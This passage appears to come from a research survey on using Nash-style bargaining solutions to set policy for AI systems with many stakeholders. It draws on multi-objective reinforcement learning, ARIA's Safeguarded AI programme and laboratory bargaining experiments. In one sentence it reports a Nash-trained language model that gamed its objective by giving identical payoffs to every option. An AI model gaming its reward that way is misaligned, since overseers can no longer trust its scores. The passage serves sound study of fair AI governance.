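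Trying more weights soon requires a lot of computation. If the weights vary in steps of 10 per cent, there are 11 ways to divide them between two stakeholders, 66 among three, and about 20 million among twenty. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) note in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that the frontier itself can grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) look for a small portfolio of policies instead of computing the whole frontier. The portfolio must do fairly well under every rule in a family that runs from helping the worst-off party, through the Nash product, to maximising the sum. In one example, a health programme that can contact only some of its beneficiaries, three policies were enough to achieve at least 60 per cent of the best score under every rule. Stakeholders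 could compare three concrete policies more easily than formulas.

However, the guarantee is loose because, when training can't find the true optimum, Kim and colleagues measure the 60 per cent against the best result their training algorithm achieved, which may be poor. Their rules also measure utility from zero, so a designer would have to add the disagreement point.

Averages over simulated runs contain sampling error, which matters most when a stakeholder's gain is small. If the households' fallback were 3.8, Q would give them a gain of 0.2, and an error of 0.1 in that gain would change the Nash product by half. Picking the best of many candidates makes this worse, because the top-scoring policy has often been overrated by chance. Developers can rerun the top candidates in fresh simulations, but more runs won't correct a faulty world model.

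Learning the best policy by trial and error may also be slow with many parties. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives upper and lower bounds on the total shortfall a system accumulates while learning to maximise Nash welfare, and both grow exponentially with the number of parties. Much of that growth probably comes from the units, since Nash welfare multiplies the parties' payoffs together and a product of twenty large numbers is enormous.

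Some methods don't compute the frontier first. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) searches directly for the outcome with the largest product of the parties' payoffs. Its program uses logarithms, so it requires every payoff to be at least slightly above zero and has no solution if one party can't gain anything.

Other methods improve an existing policy in small steps, so the starting point can determine the outcome. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) considers a mediator who knows only the direction in which each party wants to move. If two parties want to move in opposite directions along a line and the mediator weights their wishes equally, the steps cancel out and the settlement is the starting point. No change from there would help both parties, so a test for Pareto optimality wouldn't detect this dependence on the starting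 point. Developers who adjusted an existing AI model in this way could preserve its original bias in the settlement.

### Average gains and gains in each run

The four-step method averages each stakeholder's utility before multiplying the gains. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives a different objective. In this invented example, the two results in each of the first two rows are equally likely, and both fallbacks are 0.

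| Policy | Results | Product of average utilities | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | (10, 10) or (2, 2) | 36 | 52 |
| Opposite luck | (10, 2) or (2, 10) | 36 | 20 |
| Steady | (5, 5) | 25 | 25 |

Each party expects a utility of 6 from either the shared-luck or the opposite-luck policy, and 5 from the steady one. Nash's solution multiplies the parties' average utilities, so it ranks the two luck policies equally. Averaging the product of their utilities instead ranks shared luck first, the steady policy second and opposite luck last, even though both parties expect less from the steady policy than from opposite luck.

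Fan and colleagues multiply the parties' payoffs within each run before averaging across runs, because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair every time it runs. They use the geometric mean, which for two parties is the square root of the product. Taking the root doesn't change Nash's solution, but it matters when the multiplication comes first. Without the root, a gamble in which both parties do well or badly together would score 52, more than the 49 for a guaranteed 7 each.

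Kim and colleagues consider averaging first suitable for policies that run many times, so that rewards accumulate, and multiplying first suitable when only a single run matters. A policy that a coalition deploys once for several decades is closer to a single run. Even so, averaging first seems better for a bargain, because a stakeholder that fears a bad outcome can express this in its utilities, whereas multiplying first may select a policy that every stakeholder expects to be worse than an alternative.

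Averaging first is also easier to compute. In a small, fully specified environment, an algorithm can efficiently find the randomised policy with the largest product of average utilities. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always get arbitrarily close to the highest average geometric mean of utilities, even in environments without randomness. Their proof uses the problem of allocating indivisible items, which was already known to be hard. A policy could hand out the items one at a time, so finding the best policy would also solve the allocation problem.

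A policy meant to be fair within each run also needs a memory. For example, an assistant that buys dessert for a family needs a record of who got their favourite last week. Fan and colleagues built a learning algorithm that keeps a running total of each user's rewards, and it outperformed simpler methods in two simulated environments.

### Stakeholders with different world models

Dalrymple's later version of the OAA lets each stakeholder judge policies by its own world model. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what Pareto optimality then requires. At each step, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action that maximises the sum, over all parties, of

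wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations so far) × Eⱼ(Uⱼ)

Here wⱼ is party j's initial weight, Pⱼ is the probability its model assigned to the machine's observations, given the machine's actions, and Eⱼ(Uⱼ) is the utility the model now predicts for that party. A party whose model predicted the observations well gains influence over the machine's next actions. If the parties have the same beliefs, Pⱼ is the same for everyone and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weights.

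The proof uses an imaginary game in which one party is drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the initial weights. The policy runs in that party's world model and is scored by that party's utility, but it isn't told which party was drawn. The average score equals the weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, so a policy that is optimal in this game is also Pareto-optimal. Each observation is evidence about which party was drawn. If an observation was likely under party A's model and unlikely under party B's, A was probably drawn, and the policy does best by serving A. Developers could train a policy on this game directly.

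For example, suppose the grid's operator (A) gives a dry summer a probability of 0.9, the households (B) give it 0.1, and both start with a weight of 0.5. The policy can choose among P, Q and R after the summer ends, and their payoffs don't depend on the weather. After a dry summer, the operator's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the households' is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The operator now has nine times the households' influence, so the policy selects P. After a wet summer, the weights are reversed and the policy selects R.

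By its own forecast, the operator expects 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. The households expect 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Both prefer this policy to Q, which would give the operator 6 and the households 4. If both would get 0 without an agreement, this policy is also the Nash bargaining solution.

Fixed weights can't always produce deals like this. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that their robot's sensors will give the cake a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure the tint will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 27. A robot that kept the same weights after seeing the cake could not give both of them more than 20.

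Small differences in forecasting skill compound quickly. If stakeholder A gives each of ten independent observations a probability of 0.6 and B gives each 0.4, A ends up with about 58 times B's influence. Over decades, a stakeholder that was slightly better at predicting routine sensor readings could gain almost complete control. Good forecasting costs money, so this would tend to favour rich stakeholders.

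The rule discourages an operator from exaggerating the cost of Q's spare capacity, since the operator would lose influence once the machine observed the real costs. Critch still lists honesty as an unsolved problem, because a party might gain by misreporting its fallback or its beliefs.

Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own. He considers this unrealistic when one party knows that another has seen evidence it hasn't. The first party might then do better to trade some of its weight for that information. Pareto optimality alone doesn't protect anyone's fallback, so the parties still need a bargaining solution to set the initial weights.

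### After one side loses the bet

After a dry summer, the households get 0 from P, the same as with no agreement. They accepted that risk because they thought a dry summer was unlikely. They now lose nothing by refusing to cooperate, and if they can stop the system, a new Nash bargain would select Q. The operator could fairly complain that it would have accepted R after a wet summer. But if both sides expect the loser to reopen the deal, the bet is worthless and they might as well choose Q at the start.

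The parties could prevent renegotiation by deploying a system that neither of them can change. That would be dangerous if the AI system were powerful, because people may need to correct it or shut it down. Short policy periods are safer, but they give the loser regular chances to reopen the deal.

Limiting the size of the bet would give the loser less reason to walk out. If each party had to get at least 2 whatever the weather, the operator would expect 8.3 and the households 4.4, and both would still prefer the bet to Q.

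Such an agreement also arguably shouldn't count as an improvement, because the operator and the households approve of it for contradictory reasons. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this "spurious unanimity". The table shows what the deal is worth if both use the same probability.

| Probability of a dry summer | Operator | Households |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (the operator's forecast) | 10.8 | 0.5 |
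| 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 0.1 (the households' forecast) | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| Policy Q, for comparison | 6 | 4 |

The operator does at least as well under this deal as under Q only if the probability is 0.5 or more, and the households do only if it is 0.2 or less. Whatever the true probability, at least one of them would be better off with Q, and between 0.2 and 0.5 both would be. The deal fails a stricter test proposed by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, under which a deal that everybody favours is an improvement only if everyone would also gain under some single set of probabilities.

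A defender can reply that people are entitled to bet on their own opinions, and that a strict rule against such bets would bring back the question of whose science is right, which Dalrymple wanted the parties to be able to leave open. This is a good reply for two informed people betting their own money, but it is weaker for AI policy, where a negotiator might be risking the electricity supply of people who never saw the forecast. At the very least, the solver should recalculate each proposed deal under every stakeholder's model, so that reviewers can see which gains depend on the disagreement.

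### A simulated negotiation over fairness

*Bargaining Over Bias*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares four bargaining protocols in a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. The stakeholders negotiate a contract that sets three numbers for an AI system: a limit on disparities, a weight for harm, and an accuracy budget.

The Median-then-Nash protocol, which uses medians to narrow the options and then applies Nash bargaining, produced an agreement in every round, while requiring unanimity never did. Average social welfare was 4.06 under Median-then-Nash, compared with 2.54 under ordinary Nash bargaining.

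The paper defines social welfare as the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the contract. This sum doesn't measure what later happens to the people the AI system affects, so the result isn't evidence that Median-then-Nash would make the system fairer to them. Nash's solution also doesn't maximise this sum, and even P would score higher than Q on the grid by this measure. If ordinary Nash bargaining sometimes ended without a deal, those rounds would also lower its average.

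Narrowing the options made agreement reliable in a group of 20, which may be the more useful finding. Exaggeration also has little effect on a median, though a stakeholder could still misreport its preferences in the Nash stage. Real institutions may behave quite differently from simulated stakeholders.

A limit on disparities doesn't guarantee that everyone gains from the contract. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) points out that an outcome can pass a statistical test of equal treatment across demographic groups and still leave somebody worse off than they would be without an agreement.

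### Controllers that use a Nash objective

In Stolwijk and colleagues' model of a charging station, the operator and the drivers bargain over the savings from smart charging. If they don't agree, the operator serves nobody, and the drivers charge at another station that adds a profit margin to the price of electricity. A battery and two-way charging, in which parked cars can also supply power, cut costs and emissions by more than 10 per cent compared with a conventional station.

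Under Nash's solution, drivers who can't choose when to charge their vehicles tend to pay more, because their fallback is worse. Stolwijk and colleagues note that poorer households tend to have less flexible schedules, so they cap the price at the 90th percentile of the prices under Nash's solution. They report that this hardly affects the station's revenue. The cap is a working example of adding a guaranteed minimum to a Nash bargain. But a cap based on a percentile doesn't ensure that prices are affordable, because if nearly all of them were too high, the cap would be too high as well.

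Each driver's bargaining weight is the amount of energy that driver buys, and the operator's weight equals all the drivers' weights combined. So if payments are unrestricted, the operator gets half the surplus, regardless of the number of drivers.

*Incentive-Aligned Vehicle-to-Vehicle Energy Trading via Nash-Integrated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates parked cars that sell electricity to each other. Each car learns what prices to submit, and the Nash price is halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The researchers trained the system with 20 cars and tested it with 6 to 100, over 30 simulated days with cars arriving and leaving. Social welfare was 61.6 per cent higher and trading volume 62.9 per cent higher than in a conventional double auction.

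Lin and colleagues acknowledge that honest bidding isn't always the best strategy in their market. They also define welfare by the submitted prices, so an exaggerated bid can count as a larger gain. During training, the system penalises cars for submitting prices far from the midpoint, a rule intended to bring bids closer to the cars' real valuations. But the penalty disappears whenever a buyer and a seller submit the same price, even if neither price is honest.

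A controller can also recompute a bargaining solution repeatedly as a situation develops. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) describes a three-agent controller that plans 1.25 seconds ahead. The controller tries 16 ways of dividing the burden of the agents' shared constraints, computes a joint plan for each, and selects the plan with the largest Nash product.

Neural networks can learn to produce settlements. *FAIRFORMER* (2026) trains a network to divide goods by rewarding divisions with a high Nash product. The network starts with fractional shares and gradually moves towards giving each item to one person, so it returns an approximation without searching through every division. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) uses a different bargaining rule. It treats the choice of one prediction model for several groups as a bargain and compares the groups' relative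 improvements. It justifies this rule by scale independence and individual monotonicity, the properties that Kalai and Smorodinsky combined.

### Language models trained to a Nash objective

*GTAlign* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to maximise the square root of the product of the user's welfare and its own. The model writes out a table of payoffs for itself and the user, then chooses the kind of answer that scores best for both. Social welfare was 7.2 per cent higher than with the comparison methods on four sets of tasks like those in training, and 10.5 per cent higher on three other sets.

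This is a weak test of stakeholder conflict because the two sides' interests mostly align. The model's "welfare" is a score the researchers designed, and like the user's, it depends heavily on answer quality. Both are measured from zero rather than from a disagreement point. During training, the model sometimes gave the user and itself identical payoffs for every option, which made the calculation trivial, so the researchers added a rule against it. An AI system that estimates stakeholders' utilities for a solver could fail in a similar way.

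Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, give a stronger reason for caution. They tested nine ways of training language models for several goals at once, including Nash-MTL, which treats each training update as a Nash bargain between the goals. On one set of mathematics problems, where the goals were accuracy, brevity and clarity, Nash-MTL and most of the other methods made one small model briefer and clearer but less accurate. In another small model, Nash-MTL improved all three.

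Lu and Jiang's explanation is that goals that are easy to improve can dominate training. An answer can score well overall because it is short, even if it is less accurate, and rewarding such answers makes the model less accurate. They reduced the problem by raising a goal's weight when training started to neglect it. For the model that had lost accuracy, final accuracy was 0.435 with this method, compared with 0.358 with fixed weights. A stakeholder whose wishes are hard to satisfy could lose out in the same way, even if everyone agreed on fair weights.

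The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that the behaviour of methods for combining different groups' preferences depends strongly on the welfare function developers choose.

Developers can also train a model to negotiate without giving it a bargaining formula. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), two copies of a model take on conflicting roles and talk until a judge decides they have agreed on a solution. This method doesn't require numerical utilities, but it lacks guarantees like those that follow from Nash's axioms. A persuasive copy might also talk the other into a bad deal.

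### AI agents that bargain for people

If stakeholders use AI agents to negotiate, those with better agents may get better deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend in an office marketplace. An AI model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without further help. In the version that counted, where everyone had the same strong model, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

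In two parallel versions, Anthropic randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all the versions, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less (the median price was $12). In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

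The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on average, while everyone else rated theirs at 4.05, on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these versions and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

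The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to governments or companies. The failure to notice is worrying, though, because an AI policy is much harder to evaluate than the price of a bicycle. Stakeholders who vote on whether to deploy a policy may not realise that their agent negotiated badly.

Stronger models did better in other experiments too. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models from the same family got better prices as both buyers and sellers, but the seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's did. Giving both sides the same model might therefore not make them equally strong.

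*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of simulated supply chains, traces the advantage to patience. Within one company's family of models, stronger models negotiated longer and took more of the surplus, as alternating-offers theory predicts for a more patient party. Capability accounted for a range of about 17 percentage points and patience for about 40. Among models from different companies, the more capable one didn't always get the better deal.

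An agent can also fail to use its principal's bargaining power. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models negotiated the sale of a house from stronger and weaker positions. One buyer, for example, had small children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. Some models, including GPT-4o-mini, kept settling near $225,000 however strong or weak their side was. Newer models may do better, but the result shows how an agent could waste a stakeholder's good fallback.

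Stakeholders' choice of agents can also lead to a bad outcome. Madmon and Tennenholtz give an invented example in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*. Two parties each choose between a strong model and a cheap one, and the second party can also buy a tool that increases its bargaining power. Acting separately, both choose cheap models and the second buys the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. With strong models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

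Banning the tool raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the second party's payoff from 3.90 to 3.85, so that party has a reason to object. The parties could instead bargain over which agents to use, with their present choices as the disagreement point. If they can use a lottery, Nash's solution gives them about 4.23 and 4.16. Neither party would use the tool, the second would always use the cheap model, and the first would use the strong model about a third of the time.

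## Laboratory experiments with human bargainers

Economists have studied bargaining in the laboratory since about 1960, usually by paying students to divide small sums of money. These experiments show how people bargain but don't settle what a fair rule would be. They are still relevant because the OAA's stakeholders would vote on the solver's proposal, and they might reject a deal that looks very different from one they would have made themselves.

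### Equal money or equal utility

Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a test of Nash's axioms that Nydegger and Owen ran in 1975. Thirty pairs of undergraduates bargained face to face. Ten of the pairs divided a dollar, and every pair split it equally. Another ten did the same, but one person in each pair could not take more than 60 cents. These pairs also all split the dollar equally, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires.

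The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 1 cent to one person and 2 cents to the other. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives each person 30 chips, so one earns 30 cents and the other 60. Instead, all ten pairs gave 40 chips to the person who earned 1 cent per chip, so both earned 40 cents.

Utility may not be proportional to money, which complicates tests of Nash's solution that use cash. Roth and Malouf addressed this problem in an experiment published in 1979, in which people bargained over 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave a person a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, and those who didn't win got nothing. If the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, a person's expected utility equals their chance of winning, however cautious they are. Changing the prizes changes only the scale of the utilities, so Nash's solution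 is always 50 tickets each.

Each participant played four games through a computer terminal, against a different anonymous opponent each time. In two of the games, a rule limited the second player to 60 tickets. In eight pairs, each player knew only their own prizes, and in eleven pairs, each player also knew their opponent's. The table shows how many more tickets the first player received, on average, than the second.

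| Prizes | Limit on second player | Own prize known | Both prizes known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 tickets | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | None | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 tickets | 2.5 | 21.6 |

People who knew only their own prizes behaved as Nash's solution predicts. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. The typical deal was a compromise between equal chances of winning and equal expected winnings, which would have required a gap of 50 tickets. Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then varied which bargainers knew both prizes. The results depended on this and on whether each bargainer knew what the other knew.

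Nash's solution did worse in Roth and Malouf's 1982 experiment, in which 46 pairs divided chips with a cash value. In some games, each chip the second player received reduced the first player's share by two. If utility is proportional to money, Nash's solution gives the first player 75 chips and the second 37.5. When players knew only what their own chips were worth, and so could compare ch
ip counts but not earnings, most pairs settled on 50 chips each.

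Participants usually accepted inequality when it helped one player without hurting the other. In another lottery game, the egalitarian solution gave each player 30 tickets, although the first could have had 60 without taking any from the second. Seventeen of 19 pairs chose 60 and 30. In the chip experiment, 164 of the 177 agreements were Pareto-optimal. The rule that best fits these choices raises the smaller gain as far as possible and then gives the other person what is left, with gains measured in units both people can see.

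This could cause trouble for a solver that works with utilities. People who read the stakeholders' scores may compare them, although the units are arbitrary. They will certainly compare the money, jobs and electricity that each side gets. Bargainers in the laboratory accepted equal chances because the prizes were kept private, but stakeholders could hardly review an AI policy without knowing what it gives everyone else.

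### Equality against a larger total

In most bargaining experiments, an equal split is also one of the deals with the largest total payoff. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018) separated equality from total payoff in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*. They recruited 112 people at the University of East Anglia, who each played 22 games with changing partners. In each game, a pair had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three contracts, and earned nothing if they did not agree. Twenty points were worth £1, and participants were paid for three of the games.

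In the games below, each pair could choose an equal contract or one of two unequal ones, which gave one person 120 points and the other 40. The predictions assume that people care only about their own earnings and consider only the listed contracts, not lotteries over them.

| Equal contract | Nash's prediction | Kalai-Smorodinsky prediction | Pairs choosing equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 each | Equal | Equal | 95% |
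| 70 each | Equal | Equal | 83% |
| 60 each | Unequal | Equal | 79% |
| 50 each | Unequal | Equal | 46% |

Support for equality declined gradually, which fits neither prediction well. Nash's solution implies a sudden switch between 70 and 60, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution implies none. Either theory can produce a gradual decline if some people dislike inequality and others care about the total. Only 4 per cent of pairs chose the equal contract when it fell to 40 each, where an unequal one was better for one person and no worse for the other.

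Galeotti and colleagues also tested independence of irrelevant alternatives by removing one of the unequal contracts. Under the axiom, a pair that would choose the equal contract should still choose it after the removal. With an equal contract of 50, the proportion choosing equality fell from 46 to 32 per cent. Across all eleven comparisons, it fell from about 40 to 35 per cent. This is moderate evidence against the axiom, because the overall difference is only just statistically significant and the proportion rose in three of the comparisons.

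The likely explanation is that 50 each looks like a compromise when each person has a favourite contract, but not when only one does. This resembles Luce and Raiffa's objection to the axiom. A stakeholder can include a dislike of inequality in its desiderata, but not a taste for compromise, because the value of a policy would then depend on the other policies on the list.

In the chats, many pairs who faced two unequal contracts played rock-paper-scissors by typing their moves to decide who would get the 120 points. Almost all the losers complied, though nothing forced them to. This is encouraging for a solver that chooses by lottery, but the losers gave up only a few pounds.

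People were less willing to gamble when they had a good safe option. When the equal contract gave each person 70, 83 per cent of pairs took it, even though a fair draw between the unequal contracts would have given each person 80 on average. Pairs almost never used rock-paper-scissors to choose between an equal contract and a single unequal one. People may therefore accept a solver's lottery most easily when it breaks a tie between two mirror-image deals. The lotteries on the grid would be harder to defend because they mix policies that favour the two sides by different amounts.

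### A weak response to better fallbacks

When two people divide a fixed sum, Nash's solution raises each person's share by half of any increase in their own fallback. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this with fallbacks that varied randomly between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum from round to round. In one version, each person made a single demand, and both got their fallbacks if the demands together exceeded the sum. In the other, they exchanged offers freely until time ran out.

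An extra £1 of fallback was predicted to raise a bargainer's earnings by 50p, but it raised them by only about 20p when each person made a single demand and about 30p when they could make offers freely. Changes in the other person's fallback also had weaker effects than predicted. The results were similar in early and late rounds and when the stakes were moderately higher. Anbarci and Feltovich showed that risk aversion couldn't explain these results, but a simple model in which people care about each other's earnings could.

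People might disregard a fallback that somebody got by luck. In a second experiment from *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by encoding strings of letters as numbers for five minutes, at 15p per string. They then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5, so an equal split would have cost that person money. The table shows how strongly people responded to both fallbacks, as a percentage of the theoretical response.

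| | Single demands | Free offers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fallback above £5 | 27% | 67% |
| One fallback above £5 | 70% | 82% |

The option of an equal split seems to make bargainers respond less to their fallbacks than predicted. Equal splits made up 54 per cent of agreements with single demands and 42 per cent with free offers when neither fallback exceeded £5, but only 5 and 8 per cent when one did. With free offers and a fallback above £5, the response was not statistically distinguishable from the full predicted response.

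Other experiments also found weak responses. In 1993, Kahn and Murnighan varied several sources of bargaining power and found between 48 and 88 per cent of the predicted effect, depending on how they measured it. In face-to-face experiments by Hoffman and Spitzer, people often agreed to equal splits even when one of them would have received about 80 per cent of the money without a deal. Hoffman and Spitzer later found that people used their advantage more if the instructions made clear that this was acceptable. The instructions mattered more than whether people had earned the advantage, so how an AI project presents its rules may affect how hard its stakeholders bargain.

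A solver that follows Nash's theory exactly would therefore reward a strong fallback more than most of these bargainers did. In the second grid example, a contract worth 4 to the operator moves the outcome from (6, 4) to (8, 2.67). Half that shift would give (7, 3.33). Households might well feel exploited by the exact solution, even though both outcomes are better for them than no agreement. The exact solution also gives the operator more reason to lie, since falsely claiming to have the contract would gain it 2 units, compared with 1 under the half shift.

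Participants gave much more weight to a fallback when it was better than an equal split. A rule that measured gains from a common baseline and used real fallbacks only as minimums would therefore come fairly close to what people do. A rule that ignored strong fallbacks completely would fit the evidence badly.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to states and companies. A student who gives up £1 to a stranger answers to nobody, but a trade negotiator who gave up a billion pounds for an even split would have to explain it to a minister. Professional negotiators would probably exploit a fallback more fully than students do, but members of a citizens' assembly might judge the result much as the students would. *Bargaining Outside the Lab* moved a three-person bargaining game from the laboratory to a newspaper, which reaches a broader public, but newspaper readers are still individuals,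 not organisations.

### Fair rules and acceptable results

Nash's axioms can be used to describe how rational people bargain or to prescribe how an arbitrator should decide. The experiments are evidence against the axioms as a description, at least of ordinary people bargaining over money. A defender can reply that the participants were not the highly rational, fully informed bargainers Nash assumed.

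The experiments can't refute the standard in the same way. A judge's rule for dividing property may be fair even if most couples would divide it differently. Mariotti defended Nash's solution as fair when an arbitrator cannot compare what the parties gain. In the lottery games, people chose Nash's solution when they did not know each other's prizes and moved away from it when they could compare them. These results fit his defence quite well, although people who could count chips but not compare earnings also ignored Nash's solution.

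People's behaviour still matters when a rule needs their consent. If households believe that equal money is fair, a proof that the solver satisfies four axioms is unlikely to persuade them to accept much less. The designers could explain the rule, change it or let people include equality among their desiderata. Galeotti and colleagues' results suggest that many people would want some protection for equality but would give it up if it left everyone sufficiently worse off.

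None of the experiments on fallbacks and equality asked people to accept or reject a deal that a solver had calculated. People might accept a larger inequality from an impartial procedure than from an opponent who demanded it, but they might also trust the procedure less because they couldn't argue with it. A useful test would give people their own fallbacks, show them both the exact Nash outcome and a more equal deal, and let them vote on each.

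### When honesty would pay

Theorists design strategy-proof procedures on the assumption that people will be honest if lying can't help them. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* casts doubt on this assumption. It reports persistent *bid shading*, in which buyers offer less than the good is worth to them or sellers ask for more than it is worth to them. It also finds that people play *dominated strategies*, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

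People may carry over habits from ordinary haggling, where misstating one's preferences often helps. A stakeholder could therefore misreport its preferences to a strategy-proof solver and harm both itself and others. Designers would need to explain why truthful reporting serves stakeholders best and let them practise with examples before the real bargain.

People's mistakes also weaken optimistic theories of lying such as Sobel's, which require each party to find its best lie. In Anbarci and Feltovich's second experiment, 38 per cent of pairs who made single demands failed to agree, even though both members knew the sum and both fallbacks, and every pair could have gained from a deal. Stakeholders who had to guess each other's preferences would find it even harder to make compatible claims.

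### People without a say

In 1998, Werner Güth and Eric van Damme tested how bargainers treat someone who has no power over them. In an ordinary *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to divide some money and another, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Güth and van Damme added a third person, who had no say but received a share if the responder accepted.

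Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third player. Proposers made generous offers to the responder because they feared rejection, but they had no such reason to give much to the third player. *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, a 2019 paper on a related game, notes that powerless players in such experiments mostly receive fairly small amounts.

The third player did better in the version where the responder could see only that player's share. Because this share was the responder's only clue to the rest of the proposal, a proposer who offered the third player very little would have looked greedy, and the responder might have rejected the whole proposal. Publishing what outsiders receive might not protect them in the same way, because the OAA's stakeholders would also see their own gains and could be satisfied with those.

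These experiments support protecting outsiders with a proxy or a hard constraint instead of relying on the parties' goodwill. They also show why people's behaviour can't justify a rule, since students often leave a powerless person with very little and that doesn't make it fair. The experiments may understate the problem, because the third person was in the same study as the bargainers, while the people an AI policy harms might live on another continent or not yet exist.

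In experiments Akira Okada and Arno Riedl reported in 2005, proposers who could bargain with one or two others often left one out, even though including everybody produced a larger total. A smaller group has fewer people to satisfy, so a proposer may do better with a larger share of less money. A coalition choosing its members before it hands the problem to a solver would face the same temptation.

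Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) analyse bargaining between parties with different fallbacks, the payoffs they receive if negotiations break down, in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*. A better fallback always raises a party's expected payoff when everyone must agree, but can lower it when a majority is enough. According to a University of Nottingham summary, a party with a high fallback must be offered more, so the others are likely to make a deal without it.

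Majority rule could discourage some of the lies that a Nash solver rewards. An operator that falsely claims to have a valuable outside contract gets a better deal when the others need its consent, but if they can approve a policy by majority vote, the claim gives them a reason to leave the operator out.

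## Records of institutions that aggregate stated preferences

ARIA, the UK research agency behind the Safeguarded AI programme, took up the bargaining idea in 2024 and paid researchers to work on it. The researchers have published ways to decide which options a group finds acceptable, but apparently no bargaining solver. A charitable fund and a website have used related procedures for real decisions, though the stakes were much lower than in AI policy.

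### What ARIA asked for

In his 2024 thesis for the programme, Dalrymple set three tasks for a strand of work called sociotechnical integration. Researchers would design ways for stakeholders to deliberate about acceptable risks, suggest "quantitative bargaining solutions" for AI systems with several objectives, and develop a process for go or no-go decisions on each deployment, release or publication. He saw a substantial risk in learning to build AI systems that provably follow any specification, because the people affected might have had no say in the specification.

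ARIA's call for proposals followed in October 2024, offering £3.4m, about 6 per cent of the programme's £59m, to two to six teams for up to 18 months. Bargaining was one of five open problems it listed. ARIA wanted to know which mechanisms could best handle "irreconcilable differences" in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. One suggestion was a method that explores the Pareto frontier and finds a policy implementing the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of steps, which is close to the solver Dalrymple described in 2022. Another was to combine the stakeholders' *reach-avoid specifications*, which list the conditions a system should bring about and those it must prevent, into a single score for each possible course of events.

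ARIA would also accept mathematical theories, legal procedures and philosophical insights, so a team could succeed without writing any software. ARIA chose six teams:

| Organisation | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| University of Warwick | Markus Brill | Combining people's preferences about AI safety (Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems, or ASPAI) |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | Aviv Ovadya | Public deliberation about specifications for AI |
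| Institute for Law & AI | Cullen O'Keefe | AI systems that obey the law |
| Centre for Future Generations | Alex Petropoulos | Using AI to help govern organisations that develop advanced AI |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | Joe Edelman, Ryan Lowe | Starting a research field around formal models of society |
| University of Birmingham; CISPA Helmholtz Center | Pascal Berrang, Mirco Giacobbe, Yang Zhang | Checking that AI is safe without exposing private information |

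ASPAI is the closest of the six to Dalrymple's bargaining step. Its members work on *social choice*, the study of how to turn individual preferences into group decisions. They set out to combine people's views on acceptable risk into specifications that an AI system could enforce.

### Consent and vetoes

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the ASPAI project, studies which options a group can be said to consent to. Each person gives every option a utility and says which options are acceptable. A rule then returns a list of permitted options, which could include all of them or none, and somebody else chooses from the list later.

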